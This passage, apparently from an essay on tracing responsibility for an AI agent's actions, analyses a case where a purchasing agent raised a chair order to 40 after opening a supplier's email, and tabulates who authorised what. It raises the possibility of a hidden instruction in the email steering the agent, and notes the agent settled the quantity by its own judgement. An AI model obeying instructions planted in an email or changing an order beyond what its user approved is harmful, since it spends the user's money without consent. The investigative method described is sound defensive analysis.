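The supplier's email may explain why the agent chose 40. It might say that Nordholm Supply no longer sells fewer than 40 chairs at that price, in which case the model made a poor choice for an understandable reason. It might instead contain a hidden instruction to order 40, and whoever wrote that instruction may have steered the agent. The log shows only that the agent opened the email shortly before changing the order, so the investigator has to read the email. Even a hidden instruction wouldn't prove the cause, but running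 the agent again on copies of the same files, with and without the email, would help test whether the email led to the change.

| Question | Answer | Confidence | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produced the input? | A program changed the quantity; a person clicked "approve" | Very high for the change, fairly high for the click | Whether the person was Alice |
| Whose authority did the credential carry? | Alice's for the approval; Alice's, through the agent, for the change | Very high | Whether anyone altered the employer's logs |
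| Who authorised the order? | Alice, formally, if she meant to click; rule 12 didn't cover it | Moderate | Whether the click was an accident |
| Whose judgement settled it? | Perhaps Alice's for buying chairs; the model's for buying 40 | Moderate for the first part, high for the second | Whether the email steered the model, and whether Alice would have refused 40 chairs if she had read the prompt |
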